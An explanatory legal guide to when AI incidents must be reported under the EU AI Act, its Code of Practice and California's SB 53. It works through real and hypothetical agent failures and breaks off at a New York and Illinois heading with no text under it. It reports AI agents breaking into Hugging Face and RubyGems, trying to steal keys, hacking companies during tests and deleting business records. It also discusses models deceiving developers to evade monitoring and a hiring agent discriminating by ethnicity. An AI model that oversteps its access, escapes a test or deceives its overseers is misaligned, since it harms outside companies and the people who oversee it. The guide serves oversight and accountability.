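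Sometimes, though, the evidence itself is confidential. In the November assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell how much is missing, but they have to trust METR about what the missing evidence shows.

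## Checking whether an EU report is due for a high-risk system

Article 73 of the AI Act sets out the EU's reporting duty for high-risk AI systems. It covers few agent failures and will probably produce no reports before December 2027.

### When the duty starts

Pages from 2025, such as the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), usually give 2 August 2026 as the start date for the reporting duty. The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

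The Omnibus postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in another chapter, so its date stayed the same. The briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the Omnibus did not change apply from 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, and Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties. Until Article 6 applies, no system is legally high-risk, so Article 73 does not cover any systems.

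| Kind of high-risk system | Examples | Rules apply from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed uses (Annex III of the Act) | Hiring, credit scoring, marking exams | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components (Annex I) | Medical devices, lifts, toys | 2 August 2028 |

No sentence in the Omnibus postpones Article 73, so this is an inference from how the articles fit together. Another amendment supports it. For high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start, the Act applies only if their design later changes significantly. A hiring agent first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from Article 73 for years. Replacing the model that plans the agent's actions would probably count as a significant change, but the Omnibus does not settle this. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

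The European Commission's guidance on Article 73 is still a draft. The Act required guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published the draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025), but the Commission does not appear to have issued one. The draft still has blanks where some examples should go, and its interpretations could change before anyone has to rely on them.

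### Is the agent a high-risk system?

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it is used for, not how independently it works. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. An agent that sorts CVs is therefore high-risk, while one that writes marketing emails normally is not, even if it sends many of them unsupervised.

Some systems in a listed use are not classed as high-risk because they pose no significant risk, for example when they only do a narrow procedural task. An agent that converts CVs to a standard file format might be exempt on this basis, but one that profiles applicants cannot be. The provider makes this assessment itself and has to document it before selling the system, so a company that wants to avoid reporting has some room to argue that its system is exempt.

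The Act also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Did the failure lead to a listed harm?

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system counts as a serious incident if it directly or indirectly causes one of four kinds of harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets each kind.

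| Harm in Article 3(49) | How the draft interprets it |
| --- | --- |
| Death, or serious harm to a person's health | Includes life-threatening illness, a stay in hospital, lasting impairment and serious psychological disease |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Includes a power substation that would take years to replace, or essential records that nobody can reliably restore |
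| Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Only significant interference on a large scale, such as a credit system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | For property, damage that leaves it unusable for its purpose and exceeds 5% of the purchase price |

Under the property test, damage to a €20,000 delivery robot would have to exceed €1,000 and put the robot out of use. The draft lists other factors, including whether the loss affects people's livelihoods and whether anyone can restore the property.

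The European Commission's reading of fundamental rights is the most open to challenge. Article 3(49) does not use the words "large scale", or even "serious", for this kind of harm. The Commission adds the limit to keep authorities from receiving reports that need no action. A court could disagree, so a provider takes a risk if it decides not to report because its system wronged only one applicant.

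Under the draft, an indirect link between the malfunction and the harm is enough if the harm would probably not have happened without the malfunction. In one of its examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the result and makes the wrong diagnosis, and the patient is harmed. In another, a credit system wrongly marks someone as unreliable and a lender refuses the loan. A recruitment system that discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity also counts, if the employer pursues only the candidates who pass. In each case a person or organisation acted between the error and the harm, so the fact that a human made the final decision does not remove the duty to report.

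The European Commission excludes harm caused by users' wrong and unexpected use of the system. Providers that blame failures on user error, as Amazon did after its cloud interruption, could use this exclusion as an excuse not to report. But misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen still counts, and it is easy to foresee that users will give an agent overly broad permissions.

An incident is serious only if harm has happened, so a near miss does not qualify, though it may still require a notice under other rules. If a deployer has reason to think that a high-risk system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, Article 26(5) requires the deployer to stop using the system and tell the provider or distributor and the authority. Article 20 requires a provider that learns of such a risk to investigate and inform the authority. Both rules are in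 the postponed sections.

### Who has to report?

The main duty falls on the provider. A deployer that identifies a serious incident has a shorter but more urgent list of tasks under Article 26(5):

1. It informs the provider immediately, which the European Commission reads as within 24 hours.
2. It then informs the importer or distributor, if there is one, and the market surveillance authority, which is the national body that enforces the Act.
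3. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duties under Article 73, including the full report and the investigation. The draft treats a provider as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer.

The Act requires a deployer to tell its vendor about a failure and then the authority. Telling the authority makes it harder for the vendor to hide the failure, but only if the deployer recognises the failure and is willing to report a system it chose itself.

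A deployer can also become the provider. Under Article 25, this happens if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market,
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk, or
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these is the easiest to do by accident, because a general-purpose agent needs only new instructions to start a new kind of work. If the retailer told its purchasing agent to shortlist applicants for warehouse jobs, the retailer would probably become the provider of a high-risk hiring system.

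The original provider would then have to give the retailer technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. But Article 25 exempts a provider that has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Cautious providers will presumably put this in their terms. A retailer that ignored such a term would have to report and investigate failures without any right under that article to the original provider's help.

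### When does the clock start?

Under *Article 73*, the provider must report a serious incident immediately after establishing that the AI system caused it, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. A final deadline also runs from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident.

| What happened | Final deadline |
| --- | --- |
| A serious incident with no shorter limit | 15 days |
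| A person died | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious incident that is also a widespread infringement | 2 days |

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms their collective interests, or is likely to. Either the actual or likely harm must reach people in at least two member states besides the one where the breach began or where the company responsible is based, or the same company must be committing the same breach in at least three member states at once.

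A provider can't wait for proof of cause before it reports, though this is probably the most tempting mistake. An engineer may need weeks to reconstruct what an agent did, especially when another company holds some of the logs. The provider may send an incomplete first report and finish it later. In the case of a death, it has to report as soon as it suspects a link to the system. The 15 days are an outer limit, so a provider that sees a likely link on day three should report that day.

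The deadline runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, which leaves some doubt about whose awareness counts. The phrase most likely refers to a deployer that has taken over the duty to report, but a careful provider would count from the day its customer found the failure.

A company that never checks its agent's results may never become aware of a failure. The Act limits ignorance as an excuse by requiring providers and deployers to monitor high-risk systems, but an authority would have to discover the failure some other way before it could object to inadequate monitoring.

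### Which authority receives the report?

The report normally goes to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. If the provider does not know where that was, the European Commission tells it to use the deployer's place of business.

Under an exception created by the Omnibus, the report goes to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, if the same company or corporate group develops both the agent and the general-purpose model behind it. The same applies to a system built into a very large online platform or search engine designated by the EU. A hiring agent that a developer built on its own model would usually fall under the AI Office, while one that a small software company built on a licensed model would fall under a national authority. Some systems stay with national authorities even when the same company develops the model, including those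 in regulated products and critical infrastructure and many that financial institutions provide.

In June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities, according to Forkast. The postponement gives the others more time to do so.

The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. If its first report was incomplete, a complete one has to follow, which makes it hard for lawyers to keep the investigation out of writing. Until the provider has told the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. The European Commission gives software updates, configuration changes and modified log files as examples of alterations to consider. An engineer who fixes a fault before the provider tells the authority may therefore break the rule, even with good intentions.

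The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall or a ban on sales, according to Latham & Watkins. It must also notify the Commission immediately. Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the report.

### What a missed report can cost

Latham & Watkins put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower of the two is the maximum for small and medium-sized companies, and now also for small mid-caps, the EU's term for the next size up.

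A vendor with 400 staff and a turnover of €100 million is a small mid-cap, so its fine is capped at €3 million. Suppose it faces the same costs as the retailer in the earlier comparison, €2 million if it discloses and €5 million plus the fine if it is exposed. Staying silent would then cost more on average than disclosing once the chance of exposure exceeded 25%, compared with 10% if the fine were €15 million.

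The maximum clearly applies where the AI Office is in charge, because the European Parliament and Council allow it to impose these fines for breaches of any applicable provision. It is less clear whether the maximum applies where national authorities are in charge, because the Act's list of breaches that carry it includes deployers' duties under Article 26 but does not name Article 73. A national authority could rely on its own country's penalty rules. It could also treat the missed report as a failure of the provider's quality management system, which must include a procedure for reporting serious incidents.

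### Where other EU reporting rules apply

Under Article 73, some providers have to report only infringements of fundamental rights, because other EU laws already require them to report the remaining harms. This limit applies to medical devices, and to systems in listed high-risk uses whose providers have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. The European Commission puts much of critical infrastructure and finance in the second group.

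If an AI system in a medical device contributed to a patient's death, the manufacturer would report the death under medical device law. An electricity company would report a blackout to the authorities that handle infrastructure incidents. But if the company's AI system repeatedly cut off power to low-income areas first, based on a stand-in for household income, the company would also have to report under Article 73. A missing Article 73 report is therefore weak evidence that no authority knows about a failure.

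### A hiring agent that rejects applicants by ethnicity

Suppose the retailer buys a hiring agent that first went on sale in January 2028. The vendor built it on another company's model. By Wednesday 1 March 2028 the agent has handled 3,000 applications. That day a recruiter compares results and finds that the agent has advanced 40% of applicants with names typical of the majority population, but only 8% of equally qualified applicants with names common in one ethnic minority.

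The agent is high-risk because hiring is a listed use and the system reached the market after 2 December 2027. The harm is also listed, because EU law forbids ethnic discrimination in hiring, and the European Commission gives a nearly identical example. The retailer has until 2 March to tell the vendor, and must then tell the national authority. It should also stop using the agent.

If the retailer tells the vendor on 1 March, the vendor's final deadline is normally 16 March. If the vendor also sold the agent to employers in France, Spain and Poland, and it discriminates there too, this could be a widespread infringement, and the deadline would be 3 March. A widespread infringement must harm collective interests. The European Commission's examples of these are public health, environmental protection and democratic institutions, so it is not certain that discrimination in hiring qualifies.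 The vendor would still be wise to send an incomplete report within two days. Software sold across the EU tends to have the same fault in every country, so the two-day limit may matter more often than it seems.

The vendor could easily get this wrong. It might commission a three-week statistical study before reporting, or retrain the agent over the weekend and destroy the evidence. It might also argue that the retailer's recruiters made the hiring decisions, although they never saw the applicants the agent rejected.

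The recruiter's comparison matters more than any of the deadlines, because a rejected applicant sees only one rejection and can't detect a pattern. If nobody at the retailer compares the results, the vendor may have nothing to report for months.

If the same thing had happened in December 2026, it would still have been illegal discrimination, but almost certainly not reportable under Article 73.

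### The retailer's purchasing agent

The agent that deleted the retailer's orders and paid the wrong suppliers almost certainly fails the first test. Ordering stock and paying suppliers is not a listed use, and the agent is not a safety component of a regulated product. So neither the retailer nor the vendor would have to report the failure under Article 73, even after December 2027, whatever the size of the loss.

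Even if the agent were high-risk, the losses would fit the list of harms poorly. Money paid to the wrong supplier is a financial loss, but the draft's test for property concerns damage to things people use. Deleted orders are closer to damaged property, but the draft does not make clear whether business data counts, and restoring the orders from a backup would further weaken the case for reporting.

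The answer could change if the retailer also had the agent assign deliveries to self-employed couriers based on how each had behaved on earlier jobs. Managing workers this way is a listed use, so the agent would probably become high-risk. If the agent then stopped offering work to couriers from one ethnic group, someone would have to report it, probably the retailer if it had added the new task itself.

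The retailer may still have to notify the data protection authority about the deleted orders. The developer of the model behind the agent may have a separate duty to report, whether or not the agent is high-risk.

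## Checking whether an EU report is due for a general-purpose model

The AI Act's second reporting duty is already in force and applies regardless of how customers use the model. It binds only the few companies that provide the most capable models, and lawyers disagree about whether it covered the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Who has the duty?

Article 55(1)(c), as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures. They must report to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

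The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for developers, assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it.

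The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the AI Office can enforce it from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones. Developers replace their models so often that the 2027 date will matter for few agents.

### A definition written for systems, not models

Article 55 regulates models, but under Article 3(49) a serious incident has to start with an AI system that malfunctions or is involved in some other incident. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies have widely criticised the definition's vague terms. The word "system" is also a problem, because a model is only one part of a system. In the retailer's case, the vendor's model produced the instruction to delete orders and other software carried it out. On a literal reading of the definition, the system that malfunctioned was the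 retailer's agent, which the vendor may never have seen.

The two provisions are consistent only if a model's provider has to report harm done by systems that run on its model. The EU AI Act's *Recital 115* supports this reading, because it calls for providers to report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". But a recital only helps courts interpret a law and cannot create a duty by itself.

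The mismatch is a smaller problem for agents than it first appears, because even an agent in a laboratory test has tools and other software around its model, which arguably makes it an AI system although nobody can buy it. Article 55 might not require a report if someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, because copying them may cause no malfunction and none of the listed harms.

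### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter requires companies that sign to send the AI Office an initial report by a fixed deadline.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
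| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. The involvement can be indirect, and a reasonable suspicion of it is enough. The Code allows delay only in exceptional circumstances.

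OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack by 16 July 2026 but did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July, so a five-day deadline starting from that connection would have expired on 25 July. A company that monitors its agents badly therefore gets more time to report. The Code limits this advantage by requiring signatories to look for incidents in sources such as media reports, social media posts and incident databases.

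The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The root cause analysis can come later. If the company doesn't yet know something, it has to say so in the report.

The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. An incident is resolved only when the company has repaired the harm where possible and dealt with the related risks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. Suppose a developer learns on 1 June that its model was involved in a serious breach, and resolves the incident on 20 July. If it files the initial report on the last permitted day, 6 June, it must send an update by 4 July and the final report by 18 September.

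Signatories must keep the information they gather for at least five years. They do not have to keep every customer's logs that long, so the evidence may disappear before anyone recognises an incident.

A company doesn't have to file a report for a near miss alone. If a serious incident happens, the company has to report any connected patterns it has noticed, which may include data on near misses. An agent could therefore come close to breaking into several other companies without the AI Office receiving a report until a break-in succeeds.

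The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. act legal points out that the form has no field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final.

### The legal effect of signing

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign.

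A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with Article 55. According to act legal, the Commission and the member states' AI Board consider the Code adequate for that purpose. A company that has not signed has the same legal duty but must show compliance in some other way. It must report "without undue delay", with no fixed number of days.

The AI Office cannot fine a company merely for breaking the Code. But a signatory that takes three weeks to file a report the Code requires within five days will struggle to argue that it reported without undue delay.

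The five-day category also has the weakest legal basis. Cybersecurity breaches are not among the harms listed in Article 3(49), and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. A signatory could therefore argue that it owes a report only if the breach also caused a listed harm. The better reading is probably that a company that agreed to a five-day deadline for these breaches meant to report them, since the category would otherwise add very little. Latham & Watkins says the Code leaves the reporting criteria open and so gives providers some leeway.

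Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and EU confidentiality rules protect what the AI Office receives. These protections don't stop an American plaintiff from asking the company for its own copy of the report.

A report to the AI Office also may not reach the public. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, doing so only because the Wall Street Journal had asked for comment. Article 55 would have required a confidential report at most.

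### Which incidents OpenAI reported

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office but not the RubyGems or wiki incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case to the Commission. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had an incident report from OpenAI, and this confirmation was linked to the wiki at the time. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported that case. The Commission may have been referring to the Hugging Face report. If so, there is no sign that OpenAI told the Commission about the wiki before researchers told the public.

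| Incident | Formal report to the AI Office | Listed harm under the Act | Cybersecurity breach under the Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Possible, if the agents exposed personal data | Yes |
| RubyGems | None by 18 September | Unlikely on the known facts | Arguable |
| German wiki | None, according to Euractiv | Very unlikely | Probably not |

RubyGems is the hardest case to decide. The agents flooded the service and tried to steal access keys, which looks like a cyberattack, and the Code does not require the attacker to steal anything. But the breach must be serious, and RubyGems recovered within days. Euractiv reports that OpenAI could not confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws. If the five-day limit applied and OpenAI learned of its role when the researchers published on 11 September, the report was due by 16 September.

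Euractiv's article says the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported, although the headline implies that EU rules required a report on the RubyGems incident. The article also suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly, which would explain why the company reported only the most serious of the three cases.

The wiki case is easier to judge because the agents' posts caused no obvious harm of the kinds the Act lists. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, also places the case below the Act's threshold for a serious incident. OpenAI's public silence was therefore probably compatible with Article 55.

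### Did the Act cover the Hugging Face intrusion?

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is less sure that this incident was reportable. Fischer and Presta also doubt it, because the attack arguably caused none of the listed harms. They link to Bastians and Herbosch's article in support, although its summary states that the incident was reportable.

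The argument that a listed harm occurred rests mainly on personal data. Hugging Face found that the intrusion had affected some customer content. If this included personal data, the intrusion may have infringed EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. OpenAI could not safely have relied on the European Commission's suggestion that only large-scale interference with fundamental rights counts, because that suggestion appears in draft guidance on Article 73, which excludes Article 55 incidents.

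Fischer and Presta add that Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The guidance is not binding, but a developer that ignores it risks a dispute with the body that enforces the law.

The other objection is that the agents were taking part in a test. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but that term refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and nobody planned to test an agent on Hugging Face.

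One good reply is that the exclusion covers only activity before a model reaches the market, so it does little to help a developer testing a model it already sells. Another is that the harm happened at a company that had no part in the test, and it would be odd if calling an activity a test removed the duty to report damage to outsiders. *Recital 115* refers to a model's development as well as its use, and the Code covers a model's entire life. Still, an exclusion in the Act itself carries more legal weight than either text, and no court has ruled on the point.

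OpenAI probably did owe the report, given that it had signed the Code. A similar break-in could more easily escape the duty if:

- the developer had never put the model on the market,
- the agent reached no personal data and did no lasting damage,
- the developer had not signed the Code, or
- everyone affected was outside the EU.

The last condition is unsettled because Article 55 does not limit where the harm must occur. The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal is a real example. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox.

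### Enforcement so far

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative.

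In early September the Commission publicly urged developers to take incident reporting seriously, according to Euractiv.

On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She did not name the recipients, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned the Hugging Face intrusion and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

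The request for information is an early step and does not mean that the AI Office has found a breach, though some coverage calls it an investigation. The topics Virkkunen listed concern how developers contain and monitor their models more than whether they reported on time.

According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Asking for the number of incidents could reveal some that a company had decided were not serious enough to report.

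In an open letter also described by Uuk, three civil society groups urge EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to imposing fines and removing models from the market. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check those declarations. This reliance on developers is a weakness of Article 55, because the AI Office can punish a company for not reporting an incident only if it learns about the incident some other way.

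### The possible fines

Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. When it sets the amount, it takes into account any commitments the provider made under the Code.

The maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. Suppose the developer hides an incident that has a 5% chance of exposure, and its lawyers see a 50% chance that a court would decide a report was due. Even the maximum fine then adds only €15 million to the expected cost of hiding it (0.05 × 0.5 × €600 million), half of what it would add if the definition clearly required a report.

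The same maximum applies if a provider gives the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. That breach does not depend on whether an incident was serious. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore face a clearer legal risk if they leave a known incident out of a requested list than they did by not reporting it.

### What remains for a business that uses the model

A business that only uses such a model has no duty to report under Article 55. Customising the model will almost never change this. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is far more than any ordinary retailer would use.

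The business can still trigger a report by telling the vendor what happened. Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent breaks into a supplier's system to check stock and copies other customers' files. If the retailer tells the vendor on 1 June and the vendor has signed the Code, the vendor can no longer say it was unaware, and its initial report is due by 6 June. Otherwise the vendor might never find out, especially if it has agreed not to store the retailer's data.

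Signatories have to tell business customers and users about any direct channels for reporting incidents. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool, and a channel for downstream providers, which are companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. A retailer that built its own agent could use the downstream provider channel, but one that bought a finished agent would probably have to use the complaint tool.

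The deleted orders and misdirected payments would probably not lead to a report by this route either. The losses don't clearly match a listed harm, and the agent used access that the retailer had given it, so there was no security breach in the ordinary sense. The vendor could study the failure and fix its model without telling the AI Office. Only the retailer's possible duty to notify the data protection authority would remain.

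## Checking whether a report is due in California, New York or Illinois

California, New York and Illinois require companies that train the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents. The three states define the term the same way, and the definition probably leaves out most of the agent failures that became public in 2025 and 2026. California's duty has applied since January 2026. New York's starts on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's probably does too.

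### Which companies have to report

California's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This is ten times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning (extra training that adapts an existing model).

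A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Some duties apply only to large developers.

| Rule in SB 53 | Frontier developers it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Report critical safety incidents | All |
| Publish a basic report on each new model | All |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All |
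| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large only |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of models | Large only |
| Civil penalties for breaking these rules | Large only |

A start-up with a frontier model and $100 million in revenue therefore has to report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine if it doesn't. Whether the fine applies depends on the previous year's revenue, so even a very well-funded new developer could escape it at first.

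An ordinary deployer has no duty under SB 53. The retailer hasn't trained a frontier model, and fine-tuning the vendor's model would almost certainly not change this, because the definition depends on the computing power that the company itself used. The retailer also doesn't have to tell the vendor about a failure, whereas the EU's AI Act will require this of deployers of high-risk systems. If an agent run by one of the developer's customers injures someone, the developer may never learn of the injury and so never report it.

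### The four kinds of critical safety incident

| Kind of incident | What must have happened | Harm required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tampering with weights | Someone accessed, changed or copied the model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk turned into actual harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
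| Loss of control | Someone lost control of the model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | None |

In California, a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights, however capable the model, until the theft leads to an injury. By then it might be hard to link the injury to the theft.

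Catastrophic harm requires more than a large loss. The loss must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
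- It evades the control of its developer or user.

If an agent misread an instruction and deleted $2 billion of business records, the incident might therefore not qualify, because the list does not include honest mistakes. A fall in a company's share price never counts as property damage. SB 53 also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model materially contributed to the harm. This exclusion will seldom help the developer of a model that runs an agent, because the model chooses the agent's actions.

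The loss-of-control category requires much less harm, because any bodily injury is enough. Suppose an agent that directs warehouse robots ignores a command to stop, and a robot breaks a worker's wrist. The developer would probably have to report this once it found out. If the agent had followed its instructions and the worker had stepped into the robot's path, there would have been no loss of control and no report would be due. SB 53 does not define loss of control, so many real cases will fall between these two.

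Only the deception category can cover a near miss, so it matters most for agents that misbehave inside a developer's own systems.

### Deadlines and contents

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 does not define what counts as discovering an incident, so a developer could argue that it has discovered only a suspicious log until its engineers confirm what happened.

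If the developer finds that an incident puts someone in immediate danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This rule applies only to critical safety incidents. Unless the model has deceived its developer, an incident counts as one only if someone has already been harmed, so an agent that is about to hurt people for the first time does not trigger the rule.

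California's reporting form must ask for four things:

1. the date of the incident,
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident,
3. a short and plain description, and
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a model.

A developer could fit everything SB 53 requires in a report on half a page. It may amend the report if it learns more, but the law does not require it to do so or to explain the root cause. The EU's Code of Practice does require regular updates and a final report.

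*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what officials would have needed to know about the Hugging Face intrusion, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, and whether there had been earlier warnings. A developer could omit all four and still file a complete report under SB 53.

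### What the public sees

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist can't get one from the state through a records request. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first seriously consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Because the exemption covers the state's records, it doesn't stop a developer from publishing its own report, and it doesn't by itself prevent a plaintiff's lawyers from obtaining the developer's copy.

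The public gets an annual summary at most. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. California's register of required reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the legislature as the recipient and has a column for a link to each report. The governor also receives a copy.

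The first summary could easily mislead readers. If it lists no incidents, the office reviewed none that met a very narrow definition, but developers may still have had dozens of agent failures that year. If it lists one or two, the office may have to leave out most of the detail, because so few companies train frontier models that readers could guess which one was involved.

### Penalties

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A large developer has annual revenue of more than $500 million, so the penalty for one missed report is less than 0.2% of its revenue. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is 0.005%, compared with up to 3% under the EU's AI Act.

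A $1 million fine hardly affects the decision to disclose. Suppose a large developer would lose $200 million by disclosing a failure and $500 million if someone else exposed it. Without a fine, silence has the lower expected cost if the chance of exposure is below 40%. The fine lowers that threshold to 39.9%. A developer that obeys SB 53 will do so to stay on good terms with the state or to avoid the publicity of a lawsuit.

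Two other rules in SB 53 may matter more than the fine for a missed report. A developer may stay silent about a failure that isn't reportable, but it may not make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. A large developer must also follow its own safety framework, which has to describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If it promises in the framework to report a wider range of failures than the law requires and then doesn't, the attorney general could seek a penalty, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep such promises vague.

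### Reports from the public

Developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents to California through a portal linked from *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page about the law from the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing reports from the public is optional.

The retailer has no duty to report, but it could use this portal. So could a company whose systems an agent has broken into, or the researchers who traced the RubyGems packages to OpenAI. They would struggle to explain why the incident qualifies, because outsiders rarely know whether a model deceived its developer. But their report could still lead the state to ask questions, and the developer could no longer assume that the state was unaware of the incident.

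Reports from the public are also exempt from public records requests, so someone who wants others to know about a failure should publish an account as well as submit a report.

### How New York and Illinois differ

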